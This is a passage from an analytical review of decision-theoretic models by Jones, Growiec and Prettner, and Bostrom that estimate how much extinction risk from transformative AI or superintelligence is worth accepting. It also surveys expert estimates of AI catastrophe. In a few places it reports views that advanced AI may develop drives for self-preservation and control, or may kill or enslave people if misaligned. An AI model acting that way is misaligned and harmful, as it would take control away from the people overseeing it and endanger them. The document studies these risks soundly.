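where U is the total discounted utility of the future if humanity survives. With today's consumption at 1, and leaving out the size of the initial population, which cancels, Jones's formula for γ above 1 is

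U = ū/r − 1/{(γ − 1)[r + (γ − 1)g]}.

Here g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which future years lose weight. r equals the planner's discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the mortality rate. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1% and the mortality rate at 1%, so r is 2%.

For γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10% growth it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. With a singularity, which Jones defines as an immediate jump to infinite consumption, the value of the future rises only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

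| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for a singularity is 1/14, or about 7%. Current utility is one seventh below its ceiling, and ordinary growth would close half of that gap, in discounted terms, without AI. After a century of 2% growth, utility would be 6.86, against a ceiling of 7. The planner is therefore risking the whole future to get sooner to a ceiling she would approach anyway. At γ = 1 or below there is no ceiling, and she would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing and considers that view consistent with the many economic studies that use a γ above 1.

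Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so their cutoffs are higher. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a cutoff of 10% for the same AI, and someone who consumes twice as much has a cutoff of 2.4%. They all have the same utility function and differ only in how far their utility is from the ceiling. A planner who used the average American's consumption for the whole world would understate what many people might gain from growth.

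The cautious planner in this model is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. She declines the gamble because more consumption would do little for people who are already rich, not because she objects to a wide spread of outcomes in itself. If AI offered a benefit whose value diminished more slowly as people got more of it, she might accept a much larger risk.

### Longer lives

The planner would accept more extinction risk if AI also lengthened life. An AI that could raise growth to 10% might also cure major diseases, so Jones considers one that halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. At γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29.0%. Faster growth contributes very little to this figure, since the cutoff would be about 26% for an AI that halved mortality but left growth at 2%.

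The planner's utility function is concave in consumption but linear in years of life, so a second century of life at a given standard of living adds as much utility as the first, except for discounting. Halving mortality lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which raises the discounted number of life-years ahead by a third, from 50 to about 67 for each person now alive, counting descendants. A planner who cared only about this number would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction in exchange for halving mortality. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) argues that only a person's total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

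This is persuasive for a selfish individual but much less so for a civilization, because a person who dies of cancer leaves other people behind. Jones acknowledges that his planner is indifferent between the death of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance that everybody dies. Many people think the second is worse, and a planner who agreed would have a lower cutoff. So would a planner whose utility was concave in life-years as well as in consumption.

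The comparison also assumes that without AI, mortality stays at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine achieved the same halving 50 years later than AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 would drop from 29% to about 20%, still several times the cutoff for growth alone. An argument based on longer lives therefore needs an estimate of how much sooner AI would deliver them. Jones assumes the halving to illustrate the effect.

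### Caring more about the distant future

If AI has no effect on mortality and γ is above 1, a planner who gives more weight to future generations accepts less extinction risk. When Jones lowers the combined discount and birth rate from 1% to −0.45%, r falls from 2% to 0.55%, and the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. The cutoff approaches zero as r does, because AI only brings people near the ceiling on utility sooner, while extinction would eliminate an endless future near it.

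If the AI also halves mortality, the result reverses. With AI, r is 0.05% rather than 0.55%, so the discounted number of life-years rises elevenfold, from about 182 to 2,000. The cutoff rises above 90% even at γ = 3, which means that a planner who cares a great deal about the future would accept a 90% risk of extinction.

This result depends on how the model treats population. Jones holds the birth rate constant as a fraction of the population, so lower mortality permanently makes the population grow faster (or shrink more slowly). Over a long enough future, a small difference in growth rates produces an enormous difference in the number of people. Jones replies with an example in which a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the population, and she would accept a 50% chance of extinction. The example shows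 that the cutoff can be large without faster population growth, but 50% is much less than 90%, and the difference comes from the extra people. Someone who cares about longer lives but not larger populations has no reason to accept the higher figure.

### A planner who would accept almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner ask much the same question and get very different answers. In their model, humanity can refuse transformative AI and grow at 1.75% a year, or let AI take over its main decisions. If the AI shares humanity's goals, growth accelerates, and otherwise everyone dies at once. With 30% growth after a successful takeover and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% risk at γ = 1. At γ = 1.5, their preferred value, she would accept 0.28%, and at γ = 2 only about 0.001%, or one chance in 87,000. (One passage in the paper prints 0.0028% for the middle case, but the paper's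 table and its later discussion both imply 0.28%, and so does a recalculation from the formulas.)

Jones's planner would accept 4.9% at γ = 2 for an AI that delivers only 10% growth. Differences in growth and discounting cannot explain why a better AI should have a cutoff thousands of times smaller. The explanation is where each paper sets utility to zero. Jones chooses the constant ū so that a year of life has the value people place on it. Growiec and Prettner use

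u(C) = [C^(1−γ) − 1]/(1 − γ)

where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Utility is then zero at subsistence and positive above it, which ensures that anyone who can survive is better off alive than dead.

This choice fixes the value of a year of life, given γ and the initial level of consumption, which the paper describes as today's. The paper's results for all three values of γ fit an initial C of about 47,000, which would mean that people now consume 47,000 times what they need to survive. If that number is annual consumption in dollars, as it appears to be, the paper has in effect set subsistence at one dollar a year.

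| γ | Tolerated risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if that value were 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10.8 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 432 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The last column keeps the paper's growth and discount rates but fits ū by Jones's method. At γ = 2 the cutoff becomes 7.8%, close to Jones's own results. With logarithmic utility, the choice of zero makes only a modest difference, because the paper's choice implies a value of 10.8 for a year of life, not far from 6. At higher values of γ, the paper's choice puts the planner so close to the upper bound on utility that more wealth is worth almost nothing to her. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise her utility by one part in 47,000.

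Nobody behaves as if life were worth that much. At γ = 2, a person with 40 years to live would pay $400, or 1% of a year's consumption, to avoid a chance of dying of about one in 190 million. On Jones's figures, she would pay the same amount to avoid a chance of one in 25,000. Even at γ = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about $17 million. The very low cutoffs are therefore weak evidence that a society with ordinary attitudes to risk should refuse transformative AI. The paper's preferred calibration has also changed substantially. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Growiec 2026), presented at a seminar in February 2026, used γ = 2 as the baseline and gave the cutoff as one in a hundred thousand. Two months later, the baseline was 1.5 and the cutoff was more than 200 times higher.

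Jones's method works poorly at low levels of consumption. With γ = 2, his utility function reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and the function implies that they would be better off dead. With γ = 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. The function fits the people whose choices Jones used to calibrate it, but it cannot describe the poor, who plainly value their lives. Growiec and Prettner's function avoids this error by making life implausibly valuable to the rich. A more flexible function could fit both groups. Until someone estimates one, Jones's cutoffs are the more credible guide to what rich countries would accept, but neither set of cutoffs is a safe guide for the whole world.

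### Discounting and delayed extinction

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that will certainly kill everyone, but only after a delay. At γ = 1.5, with the same growth and discount rates, the planner accepts this AI if extinction comes no earlier than about 196 years after the takeover. This result is almost the same as her refusal of an immediate extinction risk above 0.28%. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after year 196 carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so she considers losing that part of the future for certain as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing all of it. With logarithmic utility, she would accept certain extinction as early as 42 years after the takeover.

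They write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. This is true of their figures at γ = 1, where the cutoff rises from 45% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 3% to 0.2%. At γ = 2, the cutoff instead falls to less than a fifth of its earlier level. Jones's model gives similar results. Patience makes the gamble more attractive when the benefits of growth keep accumulating, but less attractive when ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same ceiling on utility.

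At γ below 1, the benefits can become infinite even with discounting. If γ is 0.7, the discount rate is 3% and consumption grows by 30% a year, utility grows faster than it is discounted, so the planner accepts any immediate risk short of certainty. An infinite total gives no useful guidance, because a one-in-a-billion chance of success would justify proceeding as strongly as a 90% chance.

### Adding risk-weighted expected utility

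In both papers, γ determines both how much a rich society gains from becoming richer still and how the planner weighs that gain against extinction. Growiec and Prettner admit that a person's willingness to shift consumption between years may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk its existence, and they suggest that later work should use preferences that separate the two. Buchak's rule is another way to separate them, because the risk function R can change while the utility function stays the same.

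Suppose that Jones's planner follows REU and applies R to the total utility of the future. Adopting AI gives her zero with probability δ and U(with AI) otherwise, so its REU is R(1 − δ) × U(with AI). With R(p) = p², she adopts AI if

(1 − δ)² × U(with AI) > U(without AI)

and her cutoff is 1 − √(1 − δ*), where δ* is the cutoff under expected utility. For 10% growth, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%, and at γ = 1.01 it falls from 35% to about 19%. If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 29% to about 16%. When the original cutoff is small, using R(p) = pⁿ roughly divides it by n.

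REU thus makes this planner more cautious in every case, including the one where AI lengthens lives, whereas concave utility over consumption did not. But making R moderately convex has a much smaller effect than changing γ. With γ kept at 1.01, the exponent n would have to be about 8.6 to lower the cutoff for 10% growth from 35% to 4.9%. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it would have to exceed 200 to match the effect of raising γ from 1 to 1.5. People who disagree about this gamble may therefore disagree mainly about how much good the extra wealth would do, even if they describe themselves as more or less averse to risk.

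The two kinds of caution can also substitute for each other. A planner with γ = 2 and an exponent of about 2.6 has the same 1.9% cutoff for 10% growth as an expected utility maximizer with γ = 3. If the AI also halves mortality, the first planner's cutoff is about 12% and the second's is 26.5%. Their choices about growth alone would not reveal how much risk each would accept for longer lives.

### Waiting until the risk is lower

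So far, the planner could only accept the AI as it is or refuse it permanently. Jones notes that she might do better to wait, if research could reduce the risk in the meantime. His model can show how far the risk would have to fall to justify a delay. Suppose the AI would raise growth to 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction today. At γ = 2, that risk is well below the cutoff, but a one-year delay is still worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 0.82%. With logarithmic utility, the delay would have to bring the risk below about 0.29%, because she loses more from each year of forgone growth.

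Delay is also harder to justify if AI would save lives. At γ = 2, if AI would halve mortality, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the extinction risk from 1% to about 0.36% or lower. So a planner could accept the gamble on AI and still want to postpone it, and the case for postponing is stronger the faster safety research reduces the risk. Jones's cutoffs apply most directly once further waiting would no longer make AI safer.

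### Paying to reduce the risk

In his later work on safety spending, Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. He gets a first answer from the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the money removed the risk. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States effectively spent 4% of GDP on the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

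The effectiveness of the spending is the main uncertainty. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life)

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Even with low values of 0.1 for η and 0.1% for δ, and 180 for the value of life, society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

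Jones then runs 10 million simulations with γ = 2. He draws the initial risk from between 0 and 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from between 0 and 100%, and the time before the risk arrives from between 5 and 20 years. He also varies the value of a life and the effectiveness of spending. Optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP and is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. These figures are calculated without counting the welfare of future generations. Giving future generations modest weight raises the average to 18.4%, and drawing the initial risk from between 0 and 10% instead raises it to 20.7%.

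In a third of the baseline simulations, however, the best policy is to spend nothing, because there is little risk or because spending would do little to reduce it. Jones assumes the ranges for how effective spending would be, and ends by asking what evidence exists. The high average is a reason to look for that evidence, but it doesn't justify spending 8% of GDP on unproven programmes.

Growiec and Prettner find a much greater willingness to pay. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so this sacrifice only delays the benefits of AI by about that long. The choice would be far harder for a society that had to make the sacrifice before the growth arrived, because it would give up seven eighths of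 what people consume today.

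## Bostrom's case for accepting high risk when everyone alive will otherwise die

Jones's planner tolerated far more extinction risk once AI also lengthened lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument on that benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when, if ever, people should launch superintelligence, roughly an AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die within months, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics have. The operation may kill her at once, but it may also give her many more years. People now alive are in a similar position, he argues, because about 170,000 people die every day and, without some radical change, everyone now alive will be dead within about a century.

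Bostrom considers the question only from a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who already exist and ignores those of people who might be born later. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation.

### Launching now or never

The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in her early twenties, about 0.07%. At a constant risk, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which comes to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

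(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6%. The length of the new lives matters much more. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

These cutoffs apply to the probability that everyone dies, which may be lower than the probability that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be as high as 100%, because a misaligned AI might leave people alive. But a tolerance that high is justified only if the survivors also live much longer. If a misaligned AI killed half of humanity, which is roughly Redwood Research's expected death toll, the survivors would need more than 80 further years each for the launch to raise average life expectancy. They would be unlikely to get those years if the AI kept them alive without giving them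 better medicine.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. In his next model, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction each year. Let P be the current risk, r the rate at which it falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). His formula implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

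r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the value of living that year before launch. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the two sides are equal when the risk is 18.6%. A society that starts at a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait 9.4 years. Very fast progress shortens the wait because the research is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it because waiting reduces the risk so little.

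The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live. At the same rate of progress, someone with ten years left should stop waiting once the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best date earlier.

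Discounting future years weakens the case considerably. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. By Bostrom's formulas, the highest acceptable risk when the choice is between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72%. Assumptions about discounting and quality of life can therefore change the acceptable risk by tens of percentage points, even without risk aversion.

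### Diminishing value of life-years

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as one of 40 years, apart from discounting. Bostrom recognizes that most people don't value life this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He therefore applies the CRRA function to a person's discounted total of quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), in which each year counts in proportion to how good it is. His central value for γ is 0.26, based on studies in health economics, and he also tries 0.15 and 0.35.

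The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that assume a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and safety progress of 10% a year. The risks at launch for γ = 0 follow from the paper's formula.

| Risk if launched today | Delay, γ = 0 | Delay, γ = 0.26 | Delay, γ = 0.35 | Risk at launch, γ = 0 | Risk at launch, γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 5% | 5% |
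| 20% | none | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 20% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 9.0 years | 24.7% | 20.6% |
| 80% | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 13.0 years | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| 95% | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 14.5 years | 24.7% | 21.6% |

At γ = 0.26, caution adds one to two years to most of these delays and lowers the risk at launch by two to four percentage points. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the picture. That is true of the values he tries, and his cautious decision-maker still launches when there is a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. With faster progress, she launches at a much lower risk. If the risk starts at 80% and research halves it each year, she waits 4.2 years and launches at 4.2%, compared with 3.9 years and about 5.3% without the added caution.

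Some of the extra delay has little to do with safety. The CRRA function is steepest at zero, so the first few years of life before the gamble are worth a great deal. Suppose the risk is 50% and research reduces it by only 0.1% a year. With γ = 0.26, the best delay is 1.9 years, although this lowers the risk only to 49.9%. People wait mainly so that they will have lived a little longer if the launch kills them. By the paper's formula, a delay of this length beats an immediate launch even with no safety progress, although the paper's table lists an immediate launch as best in that case. Bostrom also tries exponential utility, which is less steep near zero, and finds that with the same 50% risk and 0.1% annual reduction, it is best to launch immediately.

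A γ of 0.26 also implies quite mild risk aversion. Someone with 40 years left and this utility function would accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years. The estimates behind this γ presumably come from questions about ordinary lifespans, and people's attitudes to a thousandth year of life could be very different.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that society should develop the system quickly and then pause before launching it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5% a year during the five years before the system is ready. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. A society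 that could skip the first five years should do so and still pause for 1.3 years. This advice depends on the rates, which he assumes rather than estimates.

### Stronger caution

Bostrom does not report results for a γ above 0.35 or for risk-weighted expected utility. The cutoffs below are not his. They apply other attitudes to his simple choice between launching now and never launching, with no discounting and no improvement in the quality of life. With concave utility over life-years, launching is better when

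(1 − x) × 1,400^(1−γ) > 40^(1−γ)

so the cutoff is 1 − (1/35)^(1−γ). Under REU with R(p) = p², it is better when (1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40.

| Attitude | Cutoff if life expectancy rises to 1,400 years | Cutoff if it rises to 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in life-years | 97% | 33% |
| γ = 0.26 | 93% | 26% |
| γ = 0.5 | 83% | 18% |
| γ = 0.9 | 30% | 4% |
| REU with R(p) = p² | 83% | 18% |
| REU with R(p) = p² and γ = 0.26 | 73% | 14% |

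Moderate caution of either kind leaves the cutoff above 70% when the prize is 1,400 years. The cutoff falls to 30% only with an extreme attitude to risk, such as a γ of 0.9 or a risk function of about R(p) = p¹⁰. Someone with γ = 0.9 and 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between dying today and living another 40,000 years. Caution matters more when the prize is only 20 extra years, because a γ of 0.9 then rules out almost any risk.

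If γ is 1 or more, no risk is acceptable, because the utility of zero further life-years is minus infinity. A person with this utility function would also refuse a life-saving operation if the anaesthetic had a one-in-a-million chance of killing her immediately. Hardly anyone would refuse, so a γ of 1 or more on this scale does not credibly describe ordinary caution.

The trouble comes from counting years of life only from the present moment. If utility depends on a person's whole lifespan, a 40-year-old who dies today has still had 40 years of life. She would have 80 without the launch and 1,440 with a successful one. Her cutoff is then about 81% at γ = 1 and 49% at γ = 2. The choice of zero point for utility matters as much here as in the comparison of Jones with Growiec and Prettner.

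A γ for consumption can't be applied to years of life, or vice versa. Jones's γ of 2 applies only to consumption, and his planner's utility is linear in years of life. A person could consistently have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life, so Bostrom's lower figure doesn't make his decision-maker less risk-averse than Jones's planner.

### Why the cutoff is so high

Bostrom's case depends largely on the predictable option, living without superintelligence, also being fatal. Suppose that people now alive have a probability s of getting 1,400-year lives without superintelligence. For an expected utility maximizer, every cutoff is then multiplied by 1 − s, so an even chance of such a breakthrough lowers the 97% cutoff to 49%. Several readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper gives too little attention to other routes to long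 life, such as anti-aging medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that very few people choose cryonics. His models do include a case in which death rates drop as soon as the AI is ready but before it is launched. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

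The gain is also in the same unit as the loss, as in Jones's result on mortality, and extra years lose value only slowly on the utility functions Bostrom uses. But someone with 40 years left might think that her life will be complete when she reaches about 70 at the end of them. Longer life would then be worth almost nothing to her, and she should accept almost no risk for it. She might accept a risk of up to 50% if the launch made life twice as good.

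Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have left, but we can infer little from it about whether they would want another thousand years.

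Finally, the model counts extinction only as the loss of the 40 or so years each living person has left, and gives no weight to people not yet born. One forum reader tested how much this matters by rerunning the first timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, even this limited concern for future people lengthens the delay from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%. About a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait.

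### Objections and replies

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom for considering only people alive today. He calls the explicit statement of this restriction a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the recommendations if challenged, while the paper still encourages developers to hurry. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also warns that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly run pause could shift development to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban. Yet in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only from one moral perspective, so Haggstrom's worry about how people will use the paper is reasonable.

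Jan Kulveit raised the same worry in the forum comments, and Bostrom granted that such misuse was plausible. Bostrom said he does not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex moral view and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

Oliver Habryka objected that the person-affecting view is not a serious basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for a very small chance of immortality. The go-or-never model supports his point, since a 3% chance of success is enough to justify the launch. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on possible future people, so the person-affecting view describes actual policy better than strict neutrality between present and future people does. Habryka replied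 that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's reply is stronger, because the rerun with a 10% sacrifice shows how much even partial concern for future people can change the answer.

Critics also object that people want more than long and pleasant lives. Kulveit mentions that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they can understand. Haggstrom expects that if average people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would dismiss the question rather than accept even 1%, but he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom replies in part that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. That may be right about living relatives, but it does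 not address the wish for humanity to continue, which Bostrom leaves for a possible later analysis.

Haggstrom also points out that the paper does not address consent, and he would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Replying to a similar point from Kulveit, Bostrom said that analysing the trade-offs can inform a choice without settling who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculations, but it supports the surgery analogy less well, because patients normally decide for themselves and a surgeon may not operate on one who refuses, even if the operation would raise her life expectancy.

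One reader noted that the simplest model treats a 97% risk of universal death the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on that model, which shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%.

Another reader objected that a badly aligned AI could do worse than kill everyone, for example by helping a few powerful people enslave the rest forever. If the launch also carries a 10% chance of a future as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97% to 77% for someone who values life-years linearly. Under REU with R(p) = p², it falls further, from 83% to 43%, because the rule gives extra weight to the new worst outcome. The surgery analogy leaves out such outcomes, since the worst that can happen to the patient is the death she already faces.

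## Deciding on AI when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

Jones and Bostrom both calculate the highest extinction risk worth accepting for the benefits of AI. To use such a cutoff, a society has to compare it with the real risk, which nobody knows. With γ = 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for an AI that raises growth to 10%. Informed people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from far below that figure to far above it.

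### How far apart the estimates are

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that 1,580 researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, and almost half put it below 10%. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

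The estimates depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts received replies from only about one in ten of the researchers it invited, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. At the Harvard event, members of a self-selected audience gave a mean estimate of about 50% before the discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In an earlier project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from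 AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" for the same event. But he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

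Some of this spread comes from differences between the questions, which covered extinction, permanent loss of power and the death of a tenth of humanity. But both groups in the adversarial collaboration forecast the same event, and their answers still differed by a factor of more than 150.

### Whether disagreement counts as ambiguity

An expected utility maximizer would combine these estimates into a single probability, but she first has to decide how. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. If she instead converts the estimates into odds, multiplies them and takes the square root, a common way of combining forecasts, she gets about 1.7%. Jones's planner would refuse the AI at 10% and accept it at 1.7%. She can therefore average the experts' estimates, but she has to judge for herself which method to use.

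Conflicting estimates do not create ambiguity for someone who has good reason to trust one of them, or a settled view of how much weight each deserves. With AI, grounds for either are hard to find. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others regard advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control. If estimates of risk follow these two views, they differ more because experts disagree about what AI is than because of noise in measuring one quantity, and asking more people would not settle the matter.

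It is also unclear how to weight people's estimates by their expertise. Field found that the least concerned participants knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety. This may be because ignorance makes people complacent, or because people who are already worried have more reason to study safety. The safety researchers, who numbered only about ten, were less familiar with some machine-learning methods than the other participants. Even finding the right expert would not remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty, although this covers all its questions and not catastrophe in particular.

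The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Milton Friedman, following Savage, rejected the distinction because he held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, answers that his two Labradors also make choices from which an observer could infer probabilities, yet the dogs face dangers whose odds they don't know. This is a good reply to the view that a probability inferred from a choice must be well founded, but it doesn't show that a planner does better by acting without a probability.

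Sunstein himself thinks that complete uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually put bounds on a probability even when they can't say where it lies between them. That seems the best description of AI risk too, though the bounds are very wide. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can list all the harmful events to which a probability might apply, which would make even the bounds provisional.

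### One planner under each rule

Suppose, for illustration, that surviving with AI is worth 1 and extinction 0. Going without AI is worth 0.951, as it was for Jones's planner at γ = 2 when AI offered 10% growth. Suppose also that one credible model of the danger implies a 0.5% risk of extinction and another implies 8%. Adopting AI is then worth 0.995 on the first model and 0.92 on the second.

A planner who thinks the models equally likely and averages them values AI at 0.9575, above the 0.951 she gets by refusing it, so she accepts. A maxmin planner considers only the worse model, under which AI is worth 0.92, so she refuses. Equivalently, the averaging planner compares her cutoff of 4.9% with the mean risk of 4.25%, while the maxmin planner compares it with the highest admissible risk, 8%. A higher cutoff can therefore lead even a maxmin planner to accept AI. If the AI also halved mortality,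 Jones's cutoff would be 29%, and the maxmin planner would accept an AI whose risk might be as high as 8%.

Under α-maxmin, AI is worth 0.92α + 0.995(1 − α), which exceeds 0.951 as long as α is below about 0.59. Similarly, a planner who averages over the models would refuse AI if she gave the worse model a probability above about 0.59. An observer therefore couldn't tell from this one choice whether a planner who refuses AI is averse to ambiguity or simply pessimistic. Telling them apart requires a choice in which a model that is bad for one option is good for another, as with bets on red and black from Ellsberg's second urn.

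The smooth rule needs a function φ, and a convenient one is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a higher a means more aversion to ambiguity. With equal weights on the models, she accepts AI if

½[exp(−0.995a) + exp(−0.92a)] < exp(−0.951a)

which holds until a passes about 9.4. That is a lot of aversion. Suppose that survival with AI depended on a draw from Ellsberg's second urn, and that she put equal weight on a 0.3 and a 0.7 chance of winning. With a = 9.4, she would think this bet no better than a known chance of 0.37. Someone with a milder dislike of unknown odds would still accept the AI.

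### When going without AI is also dangerous

So far, going without AI has carried no risk in this example. Suppose instead that without AI, other dangers such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war would end humanity with a probability between 0 and 10%. Suppose also that AI would remove these dangers. The worst case without AI is then 0.9 × 0.951, or about 0.856. That is below AI's worst case of 0.92, so the maxmin planner accepts AI. She does so whenever the highest admissible risk from the other dangers is above about 3.3%.

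The table shows the value of each option under each rule. Rules that need weights give equal weight to the two ends of each range.

| Rule | With AI | Without AI, no other dangers | Without AI, other dangers of 0 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
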